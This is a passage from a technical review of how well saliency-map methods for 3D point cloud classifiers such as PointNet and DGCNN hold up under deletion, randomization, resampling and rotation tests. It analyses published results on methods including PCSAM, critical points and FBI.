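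Tan's finding is compatible with Theorem 2. In a PointNet without T-Nets, anything the head learns about a contour must come from critical points.

The finding does count against the idea that these particular points are indispensable. Many different sets of points can trace the same outline. If Tan is right, the critical points are one such set, and another would work nearly as well. That would help explain why Dovrat and colleagues could remove every critical point and lose only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

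### Places where the explanations disagree

All the explanations predict the same score at a wing tip or in the middle of a table top, so pictures of these places can't help us choose between them. A wardrobe 2 units tall, 1 wide and 0.5 deep would be more useful. The middle of its flat top is 1 unit from the centre, while a point halfway up an upright edge is only 0.56 units away. If the inward derivatives were equal, standard PCSAM would score the point on the flat top about three times as high as the point on the edge.

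| Place | Distance factor | Channels that measure extent | Features that respond to outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of a wing | high | high | high |
| Middle of a table top | low | low | low |
| Middle of the wardrobe's top | high | low | low |
| Upright edge of the wardrobe, halfway up | low | low | high |
| Fold between a chair's seat and back | low | low | high |

Another simple test is to change α on the same trained network. If the distance factor causes the pattern, the highlighted points should spread inward as α falls from 1 to −1. If they stay at the tips and corners, the gradients must be causing it. Zheng and colleagues varied α and reported the effect on the loss, but not whether the highlighted points moved.

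Moving the centre tests the same thing. Suppose an aeroplane's wing tips are at x = −1 and x = 1, with equal inward derivatives along the x axis. With the centre at x = 0, the tips get equal scores. If we recompute the scores for the same network and aeroplane with the centre at x = 0.5, one tip is 1.5 units away and the other 0.5, so standard PCSAM gives the farther tip nine times the score of the nearer one.

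We could also compare each map with rankings that don't use the network, such as ordering the points by distance from the centre or by curvature. To estimate curvature, we could fit a plane to each point's nearest neighbours and measure how far they lie from it. Two random selections of 200 points from 1,024 have 39 points in common on average. If PCSAM's top 200 shared 150 points with the top 200 by distance on every network, we would learn little from the map beyond which points are far from the centre.

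Li and colleagues' comparison of four networks is suggestive, but it can't replace a test like this, because networks trained on the same objects may have learned to rely on the same places. Zheng and colleagues deleted the points that scored highest on PointNet and tested PointNet++ and DGCNN on the remaining points. Their accuracy also fell a lot. All three networks may rely on the deleted points, in which case similar maps would be correct. But losing the tips of an object might harm any classifier, even if the points were chosen by distance alone.

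### Randomizing the weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when we replace the network's trained weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, comparing the maps before and after randomization. In one version of the test, they randomized all the weights, either at once or one layer after another. In another, they randomized a single layer and left the others unchanged.

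For example, the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a completely new explanation. If we multiply the gradient by the input, the scores become w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. Randomizing the weights doesn't change x₁ and x₂, so part of the old map can remain.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that when Adebayo and colleagues progressively randomized an image network, its plain gradients changed a lot, but the outline of a bird always remained visible in the gradient-times-input maps. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed at all. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that the shape of a handwritten 3 was still visible in the gradient-times-input map of a network fitted to randomized data. PCSAM at α = 1 multiplies the gradient by r² instead of by pixel values, so after randomization its maps would still show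 each point's distance from the centre.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero, although the network could do no better than guess. Only two of the methods fully passed both tests.

Randomizing a point cloud network's weights removes patterns that come from training, but not those that come from the formula or the network's design. Suppose we replace the three channels in the five-point example with many linear channels that point in random directions, and leave out the ReLU. A has the largest value in about 25% of the channels, C in 39% and D in 36%, while B and E never do. The critical points are still A, C and D, so the map would fail the randomization test, but because of max pooling rather than a distance factor.

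We can separate the three causes by computing PCSAM maps at both α = −1 and α = 1 after randomizing the weights:

- If the pattern disappears at both settings, it came from training.
- If it remains only at α = 1, the distance factor can produce it without any training.
- If it remains at both, the network's design is enough to produce it.

No one appears to have published a weight-randomization test of PCSAM, critical points or integrated gradients on a point cloud classifier. The closest test is in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023), which studies a network that finds objects in 3D from camera images. Randomizing all the weights made the maps meaningless, while randomizing only the last part of the network left them very noisy but still highlighting some of the relevant objects. The paper counts both results as a pass, based on visual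 inspection of the maps.

Passing such a test is a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and still be useless in practice.

### Planting a known cue

The most direct approach is to build a task where we know what the network has to use. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) did this with images that contained both a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Plain gradients passed this test, and so did guided backpropagation, which had failed the earlier one.

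The result may differ because, when an image contains a single object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both show that object. A ModelNet40 cloud contains a single object and no background, so weight-randomization tests on point clouds could have the same problem.

Tayyub and colleagues' experiment with four-hole and eight-hole flanges (discs used to join pipes) is close to a test with a planted cue. Their maps for PointNet and DGCNN highlighted the areas around the holes, while ranking points by distance from the center would have selected the outer rim.

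On a four-hole flange, the PointNet++ maps highlighted the flat spaces between the holes. The absence of further holes there is what separates the two classes, although Tayyub and colleagues call the focus mistaken. A flat area can therefore score highly when it helps to identify the class, which supports the view that these maps reflect the evidence the network uses and don't automatically favour edges. However, this result comes from inspecting a few examples and doesn't carry over to PCSAM, which uses a different formula.

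The distance factor may have contributed to PCSAM's poor result in the test with two objects side by side, where only 44% of participants picked the correct object from its map. If the two objects have about the same number of points, the cloud's median centre lies somewhere between them, so the factor raises the scores at the outer ends of both, although only one belongs to the chosen class. But plain gradients, which have no distance factor, did little better at 51%, so removing the factor might not have helped much.

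A sharper test of the distance factor would put the cue near the centre. We could make two classes of objects that are identical except for a small bump, 0.2 from the centre, in one class. A network that learned to separate the classes almost perfectly would have to be using the bump. With standard PCSAM, however, a point on the bump would need an inward derivative 25 times as large as that of a corner at distance 1.0 to get the same score. If the map highlighted the corners instead, it would be wrong, because the corners would be the same in both classes. No one appears to have published this test for point clouds.

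## Does removing the highlighted points change the prediction?

Removing the highlighted points changes the prediction if we recompute the scores after every few deletions. Deleting 200 of 1,024 points this way makes PointNet misclassify about half of the objects it had labelled correctly. Deleting points in the order of a single finished map usually has less effect, and in one test on DGCNN it had very little. Published pictures often show this kind of map.

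### How the deletion test works

In a deletion test, we remove points in order from highest score to lowest, run the network on the remaining points and record how often it still predicts the correct label. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when we delete points at random. Deleting points is simpler than deleting pixels from a photograph, because deleted pixels have to be replaced with something.

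The result depends partly on whether we score the points once or rescore them as we delete points. In the five-point example, rescoring makes PCSAM delete A and B instead of A and D, which lowers the class score by 2.4 instead of 1.1. But the initial map gives B a score of zero, so the larger drop is evidence for the procedure of alternately scoring and deleting, and little evidence for the map itself.

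We must also choose how many points to delete and how to summarize the result, and these choices can change which map ranks higher. Suppose deleting a fifth of the points according to one map lowers accuracy to 50%, where it stays as more points are deleted. With a second map, accuracy is 85% after a fifth of the points are deleted but 10% after half are. The first map ranks higher if we measure accuracy after deleting a fifth of the points, but the second ranks higher if we use the area under the whole curve.

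Accuracy can also miss large effects on the class score. If removing the points lowers the probability of "chair" from 0.99 to 0.51, the prediction still counts as correct.

### Deleting 200 points, five at a time

Zheng and colleagues deleted 200 of the 1,024 points in each ModelNet40 test cloud. They removed the highest-scoring points with the iterative version of PCSAM and the lowest-scoring points in a single pass.

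| Network | Random points deleted | Highest PCSAM scores deleted | Lowest PCSAM scores deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7% | 44.3% | up to 91.4% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | up to 91.1% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | up to 91.3% |

They also tried several ways of deleting critical points from PointNet, including picking them at random. The most damaging method deleted the points that supplied the most channels and recounted after each round, which reduced accuracy to 58.1%. PCSAM reduced it by about 14 percentage points more. The gap was wider on 3D-MNIST, where accuracy was 49.2% after PCSAM, 80.0% after deletion by channel count and 94.8% after random deletion.

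PointNet still scored over 80% after 600 randomly chosen points were deleted, but nearly zero when the 600 points were selected using PCSAM. Guessing among 40 classes would give about 2.5%. Accuracy can fall below that level because PCSAM pushes predictions away from the true label by computing the loss for that label and repeatedly deleting points that support it.

The gain in the last column also comes from using the true label. Suppose PointNet labels a vase "flower pot". The points with the lowest scores are the ones that count most against "vase", so deleting them pushes the output towards the right answer. If the scores were computed with the predicted label instead, the same procedure would delete the evidence against "flower pot" and reinforce the mistake. No one could reach the 91.4% accuracy in practice, because computing these scores requires knowing the true label.

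The drops in accuracy depend less on knowing the true label. Removing points from an object can lower accuracy only if the network labels the object correctly to begin with. In that case the predicted label is the true label, so we could compute the same first map using the predicted label.

### Deleting up to 90% in a fixed order

Levi and Gilboa deleted between 10% and 90% of the points and measured the area under the accuracy curve, so lower numbers mean accuracy fell sooner. They appear to have ranked the points only once, because they deleted the remaining points in random order when the critical set ran out, which wouldn't have been necessary if they had recomputed the set.

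| Ranking | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.65 | 55.60 |
| Critical points | 64.08 | 51.66 |
| Plain gradients | 61.95 | 50.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 59.51 | 41.38 |
| LIME, slow setting | 50.68 | 34.80 |
| FBI | 39.20 | 41.05 |

LIME fits a simple model to the network's output on many copies of a cloud, each with some points missing. Its slow setting took 50 seconds per cloud. A faster setting took about half a second but did worse than plain gradients on both networks.

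Critical points and plain gradients barely beat random deletion. Levi and Gilboa suggest this is because so many points tie at zero. These ties matter more because the test deletes so many points. If their PointNet had critical sets of the usual size, about 42% of the cloud, then the critical-point ranking was random for the last 60% of the test's range. The table from Zheng and colleagues covers only cuts of up to 200 points, about an eighth of that range.

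Ties can't fully explain this, because nearly every point in DGCNN has some gradient and plain gradients still did poorly there. A more likely cause is that neighbouring points can substitute for each other. A gradient can be large at one point and small at the point beside it, so deletion in a fixed order removes the first point but leaves its neighbour, which supplies almost the same value.

This problem affects FBI less. Neighbouring points tend to have similar features and therefore similar FBI scores, so a point and its substitutes are removed at about the same time. This made a very large difference on PointNet but a much smaller one on DGCNN, where integrated gradients did almost as well as FBI and LIME did better.

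FBI does very well in this test even though it gives the same map for every class. Deleting the parts with the largest features probably weakens the evidence for many classes at once. Doing well in this test therefore doesn't show that a map picks out the evidence for any particular label.

The areas also complicate comparisons between networks. Zheng and colleagues call DGCNN the most robust of their three networks and PointNet the most sensitive, and infer that DGCNN depends more on the cloud as a whole. But under random deletion, DGCNN has the smaller area, 55.60 against PointNet's 68.65. Both results can be right because DGCNN loses little accuracy when 200 points are deleted, but its accuracy drops sharply once fewer than about 512 remain, and much of a test that deletes up to 90% of the points falls in that range.

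### Why PCSAM looks strong in one paper and weak in another

Levi and Gilboa tested plain gradients, which lack PCSAM's centre and distance factor, so their table doesn't contradict the results above. Li and colleagues tested PCSAM by deleting 500 points from each cloud and measuring DGCNN's accuracy.

| Ranking | Accuracy left | Time per cloud |
|---|---|---|
| PCSAM, one pass | 89.87% | 0.05 s |
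| PCSAM, 20 passes | 79.86% | 0.85 s |
| Critical Points++ | 75.08% | 0.01 s |
| InfoCons, one pass | 73.50% | 0.01 s |
| LIME3D, 100 runs | 67.99% | 0.54 s |
| InfoCons, 20 passes | 63.70% | 0.29 s |
| LIME3D, 1,000 runs | 45.22% | 4.54 s |

One-pass PCSAM comes last by a wide margin. In another experiment, Li and colleagues measured 92.30% accuracy for an ordinary DGCNN. If the network in this test was similar, deleting almost half the cloud in PCSAM's order lowered accuracy by only two or three percentage points. The table has no row for random deletion, so we can't tell whether the one-pass ranking was better than a random one.

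Part of the disagreement between the papers comes from the number of passes. In this table, going from one pass to 20 lowers the accuracy by another 10 percentage points, with the same network and number of deletions. Zheng and colleagues, who deleted 200 points over 40 passes, also found that more passes did more damage to PointNet.

How the methods compare also depends on how many points are removed. Li and colleagues note that InfoCons may not beat PCSAM when only a few points are removed, since PCSAM uses the true label, but that InfoCons does better when more are removed. A method that finds the most damaging small group can be poor at ranking the next 300 points. One-pass PCSAM is especially likely to have this problem, because a point gets little or no score if other points have higher values in all its channels, until those points are removed.

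These differences don't fully explain the numbers for DGCNN.

| Test | Points deleted | Passes | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 200 | 40 | 64.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 500 | 20 | 79.86% |
| Li and colleagues | 500 | 1 | 89.87% |

Deleting 300 more points should lower accuracy further, even if the extra points are badly chosen, but accuracy was 16 percentage points higher. For their pictures, Li and colleagues deleted 10 points in each of 20 passes, 200 in total. They don't say how they chose the other 300 in the accuracy test. They may have deleted 25 per pass or taken the extra 300 from the last map. Either would weaken PCSAM somewhat, but neither seems enough to explain the gap.

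The two studies also used different versions of DGCNN. Zheng and colleagues built on the original DGCNN code, while Li and colleagues used a later reimplementation that combines max pooling with average pooling. Averages change little when a small group of points is removed, so removing points might be less likely to change this version's predictions.

A coding mistake could also produce such a result, because code that followed the reversed instructions in the PCSAM pseudocode would delete the least supportive points first and leave accuracy high. Nothing in the paper by Li and colleagues indicates that this happened. Running the code with both the reversed and the corrected instructions on one trained DGCNN would show whether it did.

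Whatever the cause, the 44.3% doesn't validate the coloured maps Zheng and colleagues published, because they made those maps in one pass and the test used 40. They plot how the number of passes affects the result but don't state the one-pass result in the text. The nearest figure, 89.87% for DGCNN, is discouraging.

We could show what the test measured by colouring each point according to the round in which it was deleted, as Li and colleagues do in some of their comparisons. In the five-point example, if we stopped after two deletions, the picture would mark A as first and B as second, and leave D blank. But only A's colour would come from the original cloud, because A would already be gone by the second round. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage of InfoCons that its one-pass map doesn't require changing the cloud in this way.

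### Are critical points critical?

PointNet's accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points when Dovrat and colleagues deleted every critical point. This seems odd given the channel-count test, where deleting 200 points, fewer than half the average critical set, reduced accuracy to 58.1%.

Recounting explains most of this, as it did for A and B. If we delete all the critical points at once, their neighbours remain and supply nearly the same values. If we delete a few and recount, the neighbours become critical and we delete them too. After 40 rounds, whole regions may be gone. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which shows only that the critical set is sufficient.

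Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, approached the question by moving points. They looked for the smallest set of points whose movement changes the label and then checked how many of these were critical. Their search minimizes

λ₁‖a‖₀ + λ₂D(P, P′)

on the condition that the label changes. The vector a has a 1 for each point that moves and a 0 for each point that stays, and ‖a‖₀ is the number of ones. D measures how far the altered cloud P′ is from the original P, and the two weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. A count changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. Kim and colleagues therefore let each entry of a take any value between 0 and 1 and penalized the sum. At the end they treated every point with a nonzero entry as moved. The entries started at random values close to 0 or 1, so the search had no built-in preference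 for critical points.

Kim and colleagues' search changed PointNet's label for 89.4% of ModelNet40 objects and moved 36 points on average. About half of the moved points were critical, and about 80% were either critical or among the five points nearest to a critical one. They take this as a sign that their search finds the critical points.

But these figures don't show how much overlap to expect by chance. If 42% of the cloud is critical, 36 random points would include about 15 critical ones, and the search found about 18. The figure for nearby points is no more persuasive, because more than 90% of all points would be critical or close to a critical one by this definition if critical points were scattered at random. These estimates are rough because critical points cluster, which lowers the 90% figure, and the size of the critical set varies between networks. They still suggest that the points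 in the attack are only weakly linked to the critical set.

On ScanObjectNN, starting the search from the critical points rather than at random reduced the number of points needed from 37 to 29, but it also lowered the success rate from 90.2% of objects to 88.0%. Critical points are a reasonable place to begin an attack, though the search does about as well without them.

Kim and colleagues also used the selection rules from earlier deletion studies to choose which points to move. The table gives their results for PointNet on ModelNet40.

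| Points chosen for moving | Label changed | Average number moved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.56% | 413 |
| Critical points | 18.99% | 50 |
| Points supplying the most channels | 63.15% | 303 |
| Lowest PCSAM scores | 55.97% | 358 |
| Highest PCSAM scores | 58.39% | 424 |
| The search by Kim and colleagues | 89.38% | 36 |

PCSAM's highest-scoring points had a large effect when Zheng and colleagues deleted them, but here they were hardly better than random points or PCSAM's lowest-scoring points. A very low score means that the loss would fall steeply if the point moved inward, so the network is sensitive to that point too, and an attacker can raise the loss by moving it outward.

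The comparison with the search in the last row is uneven because the altered clouds in the random and PCSAM rows stayed within about 0.0025 of the originals, while the search allowed a distance of about 0.019. Small movements need many points to have an effect. But the random and PCSAM rows have almost the same distance, so they can be compared with each other. They show that a ranking that works for deletion doesn't necessarily work for small movements.

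Moving a point far enough can raise pooled values, which deleting points cannot do. This may be why Tan and Kotthaus usually needed to move only one point to change the prediction.

### Missing evidence or an unfamiliar shape?

Accuracy may fall for at least two reasons. The deleted points may have carried the evidence for the label, or the remaining cloud may be so unlike the training data that the network's output no longer means much. Li and colleagues warn that, in their own test, a larger drop may come from deleting points in places that push the cloud "off the data manifold", meaning away from the kind of shapes the network has learned from.

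The warning matters most for LIME3D, the method that did best in their table. LIME3D scores points by deleting many groups of them and measuring how the output changes. If a hole in a certain place disrupts the prediction for reasons unrelated to the object's class, the points deleted from that place get high scores. The deletion test then makes the same kind of hole, and the resulting fall in accuracy counts in LIME3D's favor. LIME3D may well be the most faithful method in the table, but the test can't show this because it has the same weakness as the method.

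Dovrat and colleagues provide some numbers on how much unfamiliar inputs can matter, although they weren't testing saliency maps. They reduced each cloud by farthest point sampling and gave the reduced clouds to a PointNet trained on full clouds. They also trained new PointNets on clouds of each reduced size.

| Points left | Trained on 1,024 points | Trained on the reduced clouds |
|---|---|---|
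| 1,024 | 87.3% | 89.2% |
| 256 | 81.2% | 88.1% |
| 128 | 68.1% | 87.9% |
| 64 | 49.4% | 86.1% |
| 32 | 29.7% | 82.2% |

The middle column is for a PointNet without T-Nets and the right-hand column is for the full version, a difference that accounts for about two percentage points of each gap. At 64 points, the network trained on full clouds has lost 38 percentage points of accuracy, while a network trained on such sparse clouds has lost three. The 64 points therefore still contain almost all the information needed for the label, and most of the fall must come from giving the network a kind of input it never saw in training.

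The problem also appears when we add points. A PointNet trained on 32-point clouds reached 82.2% accuracy on clouds of that size but only 46.6% on the full 1,024-point clouds, even though these had no points missing.

This affects the area under the curve. Levi and Gilboa delete up to 90% of the points, which leaves about 100, and a network trained on full clouds does badly with so few even when they are evenly spread. The same problem applies to every ranking in their table, including the random one, so it doesn't explain why FBI beats random deletion on PointNet. But it does mean we shouldn't read the lower part of each curve as the loss of important evidence.

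Accuracy depends on where the points are as well as how many there are. PointNet recognized 16% of the cars from 64 evenly spread points, but 91% from 64 points chosen by the sampling network S-NET.

The random-deletion results show that the clouds are still dense enough for all three networks after 200 deletions. The problem is more likely the hole that iterative PCSAM leaves by deleting clustered points, whereas random deletion thins the cloud evenly. ModelNet40's training clouds come from complete CAD models and have no such holes.

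In DGCNN, a hole also changes the features of the remaining points near it. On a flat, evenly sampled surface, cutting a round hole of 200 points removes at least one of the 20 nearest neighbours from about 150 surrounding points. Their new neighbours all lie on the side away from the hole, so EdgeConv then computes features at the rim like those at the edge of a table top or a wing. Scattered deletion changes nearly every neighbour list, but the new neighbours lie on all sides, and DGCNN keeps an accuracy of 89–91%.

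Some of Zheng and colleagues' examples suggest that the deleted points carried real evidence of what the object was. They report that deleting 5% of a bench's points can mislead people as well as the network, and that people mistook several other altered clouds for different objects. If a lamp without its base no longer looks like a lamp, it is reasonable for the network to change its label. But these are selected pictures, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the network.

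A full list of the new labels would help explain why the predictions changed. If chairs that lose their backs become stools, the deletions have probably removed evidence. If chairs, lamps and aeroplanes all turn into the same unrelated class, the network is probably reacting to the damage. Any deletion test already produces these labels, so the list would take no further runs.

We could also delete the highlighted points from every training cloud, train a new network and see whether it can still classify the objects, though this would take more computation. If it could, the deleted points weren't the only source of evidence, and much of the original fall in performance would be due to unfamiliar holes or to the particular features the first network had learned to use. The first network might still have relied on the deleted points. For example, it might have recognized chairs by their backs,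 while a new network trained on backless chairs might learn to use the legs.

A better random control would be easy to run and would address the holes directly. We could pick one random point and delete the 200 points closest to it, instead of scattering 200 random deletions over the object. Zheng and colleagues and Levi and Gilboa compare their maps only with scattered deletion, and the accuracy table from Li and colleagues has no random control at all. If PointNet stayed near 88% with a random patch missing, its fall to 44.3% would have to depend on which points PCSAM chose. If patches at the same distance from the centre as PCSAM's lowered accuracy nearly as much, then most of the fall would come from losing any outer part of the object, and a map that coloured points by their distance from the centre would have done almost as well.

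## Does the map stay the same when the object is resampled or rotated?

A ModelNet40 object is a surface, and the 1,024 points are a random sample of it. If Qi and colleagues had sampled the same chair again, they would have got different points. A map that explains why the network classifies the object as a chair should highlight the same places both times. Critical points often fall in different places because of how max pooling selects them. Rotation is a harder case because it can change what the network computes.

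### Why resampling moves the critical points

In a PointNet without T-Nets, each channel is a fixed function of a point's position, so it has a peak somewhere on the object's surface. A sampled point rarely lies exactly on that peak. If the channel falls off evenly around the peak, the pooled value comes from the nearest sampled point, which is a different point in a new sample.

Resampling barely changes the pooled value, though. Suppose the surface is a sphere of radius 1 and the channel's value is 1 − d² at distance d from its peak. With 1,024 random points, the nearest is about 0.055 from the peak on average, and the average pooled value is 0.996. A new sample typically changes the pooled value only in the third decimal place.

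A similar argument covers any two clouds. Qi and colleagues measure how close two clouds are by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other. If a channel changes by at most L per unit of distance, its pooled values for the two clouds differ by at most L times the Hausdorff distance. This is because the point with the highest value in one cloud has a point within that distance in the other, whose value is lower by at most L times the distance. For two samples of the sphere, the distance is about 0.17, so the guarantee is weak when L is large.

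Redrawing only half the points still replaces most of the winners. If we keep a random 512 points and redraw the other 512, a channel's old winner has a 1/2 chance of being kept. If it is kept, it has a 2/3 chance of scoring higher than all 512 new points, so the channel has the same winner only a third of the time.

How far a critical point moves when the object is resampled depends on the shape of the channel's peak. If the channel peaks at the tip of a wing, the new critical point is probably close to the old one. But a channel that rises towards the front right of a wardrobe is equally high along the whole upright edge, so its critical point may be near the top in one sample and near the floor in the next. This may be why Levi and Gilboa found the choice of critical points nearly random away from an object's prominent parts.

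### Jumps between neighbouring points

Levi and Gilboa's proof that a critical-point map can't be smooth is their Proposition 2. It concerns the map's Lipschitz constant K, which is the smallest number for which

|s(xᵢ) − s(xⱼ)| ≤ K · |xᵢ − xⱼ|

holds for every pair of points, where s is 1 for critical points and 0 for all others. The proposition assumes that the links between nearest neighbours join the whole cloud together, that no link is longer than h, that the network doesn't mix points before pooling, and that the cloud has more points than the network has channels. It concludes that K is at least 1/h, because at least one link must join a critical point to a point that isn't critical.

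With neighbours up to 0.1 apart, K is at least 10. Sampling the same object with about a hundred times as many points reduces that spacing to 0.01 and raises the lower bound on K to 100.

The same bound applies to any yes-or-no label that takes both values on a connected cloud, so it is a weaker criticism of critical points than it sounds. If a person correctly marked every point on a cup's handle, K would also be at least 1/h, even though the marked region would stay the same in every new sample.

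The bound also doesn't depend on the number of jumps. With 42% of the points critical, about 49% of neighbouring pairs would have different scores if the critical points were scattered at random, but only a few per cent would if they formed one compact patch. The percentage of neighbouring pairs with different scores would be more informative about a map than K is.

### When is a changed map wrong?

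*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) starts from the rule that if a transformation never changes a network's output, the saliency map should follow the transformation. If we shuffle the points in a file, for example, each point should keep its score. The paper measures this with the cosine similarity between the map of the transformed input and the original map after the same transformation, where 1 is a perfect match.

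The ModelNet40 experiment covered only reordering, with 50 random point orders for each of 1,000 objects. Methods that use a random baseline, such as Gradient SHAP, aren't guaranteed to pass this test, because the baseline isn't reordered along with the points.

Resampling doesn't quite fit this framework, since it replaces the points and leaves the output only nearly unchanged. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn that a small departure from exact invariance can matter a lot. They trained image networks whose predictions stayed almost the same when the image was rotated or reflected, but during training the gradients stopped rotating or reflecting with the image.

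For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(100x) always stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope varies between 0 and 2. The gradient is correct at every position, but it is a poor guide to what matters in the object if a tiny shift can double it or reduce it to zero.

Critical points correctly identify which points supplied the pooled values in one sample, but they don't show which parts make the object a chair. If two samples have nearly the same global feature, the classifier head receives nearly the same input, so a large difference between their maps comes from the method used to make them.

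Comparing global features is safer than comparing labels, because a network might classify an object as a chair in two orientations based on its legs in one and its back in the other. In that case, the map should change.

### Rotation

In the five-point example, a quarter turn anticlockwise moves A to (0, 1) and D to (0.8, 0.2). The class score falls from 3.8 to 2.4, and D now supplies all of it. Removing A lowered the score by 0.3 before the turn but has no effect after it. A map that left the scores of A and D unchanged after the turn would be wrong.

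Levi and Gilboa measured how much rotation changes FBI, the sum of a point's feature sizes before pooling. They divided the change in each point's FBI by its original value and averaged the results over points, objects and rotation strengths. LGR-Net is a network built to be insensitive to rotation, and RPC combines the most robust parts of other networks.

| Network | Accuracy on rotated objects | Average change in FBI |
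|---|---|---|
| LGR-Net | 91.1% | 1% |
| GDANet | 78.8% | 52% |
| DGCNN | 78.5% | 174% |
| RPC | 76.8% | 215% |
| PointNet | 59.1% | 2,873% |

The networks whose scores change more are also less accurate, which is consistent with the maps changing because the networks' responses change. The 1% figure for LGR-Net also supports this explanation, since the same formula gives a stable map on a stable network.

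Dividing by the original score gives enormous weight to points that started near zero, so PointNet's 2,873% doesn't show that a typical point's score changed 29-fold. If 97 of 100 points didn't change and three rose from 0.001 to 1, the average change would be 2,997%. Many of PointNet's features are exactly zero, so some of its points may well start with very low scores.

FBI is also computed without the classification head. In the five-point example, the quarter turn changes FBI by 32% on average, but only the scores of B, C and E change. A and D stay at 1.0, although their effects on the class score change the most.

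Shen, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, used a measure that does include the head. They divided each ModelNet10 object into 32 regions and estimated each region's contribution to the score of the true class. They then rotated the object by up to 45 degrees about each axis and recorded the gap between each region's highest and lowest contributions, as a share of the total size of all contributions.

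The average gap was 0.159 for PointNet and 0.174 for DGCNN. An average region contributes 1/32 of the total, or 0.031, so these gaps are about five times the average contribution. On this measure PointNet is slightly more stable than DGCNN, which is another reason not to take the ratio between 2,873% and 174% literally.

Training on objects rotated about random axes reduced the gap from 0.155 to 0.057 for PointNet and from 0.173 to 0.052 for DGCNN. Rotating the training objects about only one axis, as many training recipes do, helped much less, with gaps of 0.108 for PointNet and 0.158 for DGCNN. A rotation-invariant version of DGCNN had a gap of only 0.010.

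Shen and colleagues also report that the regions most sensitive to rotation are usually at edges and corners and tend to have large contributions. Sensitivity to rotation correlated with contribution at 0.65 for PointNet and 0.79 for DGCNN. For PointNet, sensitivity to shifting the object correlated with contribution almost as strongly (0.64). Part of the correlation arises because a large contribution has more room to vary. Even so, the places that maps most often highlight may be the ones where a map from a single orientation is least reliable.

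### Stray points and real scans

A stray point outside the upper-bound shape changes the map. It exceeds the old maximum in at least one channel, which raises the pooled value there and makes the point critical.

In their work on refocusing, Levi and Gilboa trained two networks to classify an object from only 600 of its points. The first used the points that supplied the most channels, and the second used those that supplied the fewest. On clean objects, the first network's accuracy was 91.1% and the second's was 91.0%. After they scattered stray points around the objects, the first network's accuracy fell to 43.2% because the stray points now ranked among those supplying the most channels. The second network's accuracy was 90.3%.

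They summarize how concentrated a map is with a number called focus:

f = 1 − H / ln N

Here N is the number of points and H is the entropy of their shares of influence. Focus is 0 if all points have equal shares and 1 if a single point has all the influence. If 429 of 1,024 points shared the influence equally, focus would be 0.13; if 100 did, it would be 0.34. Stray points usually raised DGCNN's focus and missing parts lowered it, and accuracy was worse when focus was far above or below its usual range. An unusual value is therefore an easily computed warning that the map, and perhaps the label, comes from a damaged cloud.

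Missing parts can move critical points much farther than resampling does. If a scan lacks a chair's back, the channels that peaked there have no nearby replacement point, and their new maxima may be on the seat or the legs.

Levi and Gilboa took networks trained on ModelNet40 and tested them on the real scans of chairs in ScanObjectNN. GDANet got 43.59% right, RPC 41.03% and DGCNN 38.46%. The networks ranked in the same order in the separate test with strays, where those that gave the strays a smaller share of the total FBI were more accurate. But the chair percentages match 17, 16 and 15 correct answers out of 39. If the test contained 39 chairs, or 78, each network was only one or two chairs ahead of the next, which is too little to establish a trend.

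An artificial background gives a clearer comparison. In *Verifiability and Predictability*, Shen and colleagues placed 500 points from objects of other classes around each ModelNet40 object and measured how much noise each point tolerated at a late layer. Background points tolerated about 3 times as much noise as object points in PointNet, 3.8 times as much in DGCNN, 9 times in RSCNN and only 1.1 times in PointSIFT. These ratios are converted from the differences between logarithms that the paper reports. A faithful map of PointSIFT would therefore highlight the background almost as strongly as the object.

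### Training the same network again

Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights may reach the same accuracy with different channels, so their critical points can differ. Both maps can still be correct, but neither describes how networks in general recognize a chair.

Some agreement will occur by chance. If each copy of the same 1,024-point cloud has 429 critical points, two random selections of that size would share about 180 points. The scoring formula can also create agreement. Li and colleagues suspect this is why PCSAM produces corner clusters on very different networks.

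Comparing the two maps by eye isn't enough to judge their agreement. In the image experiments of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, integrated-gradient maps still looked much like the originals after the network's top layers were given random weights, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

The training method affects the map. Levi and Gilboa compared FBI maps of bottles and cones, which look the same from every side. A DGCNN trained on class labels gave higher scores to the front, while two DGCNNs trained without labels, one with OcCo and one with CrossPoint, gave nearly symmetric maps. Levi and Gilboa suggest that the preference for the front may come from objects such as cups, if most of those in the training data have their handles at the front. The evidence is a few selected pictures, and they compare training methods rather than repeated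 runs of one method.

### How to use a single map

A reader with access to the network can resample the surface, perhaps 20 times, compute a map for each sample and average the scores within small patches of the surface. For a scan, the reader can draw repeated subsets from the full set of points instead. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that averaging over all of a network's exact symmetries makes an explanation invariant, and they advise adding samples until the explanation is stable enough. Resampling isn't an exact symmetry, but the same approach is sensible when resampling hardly changes the global feature.

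For critical points, the average shows how often each patch supplies a maximum. If the true frequency is 42%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 samples and 5 points with 100 samples, so small differences in colour are unreliable.

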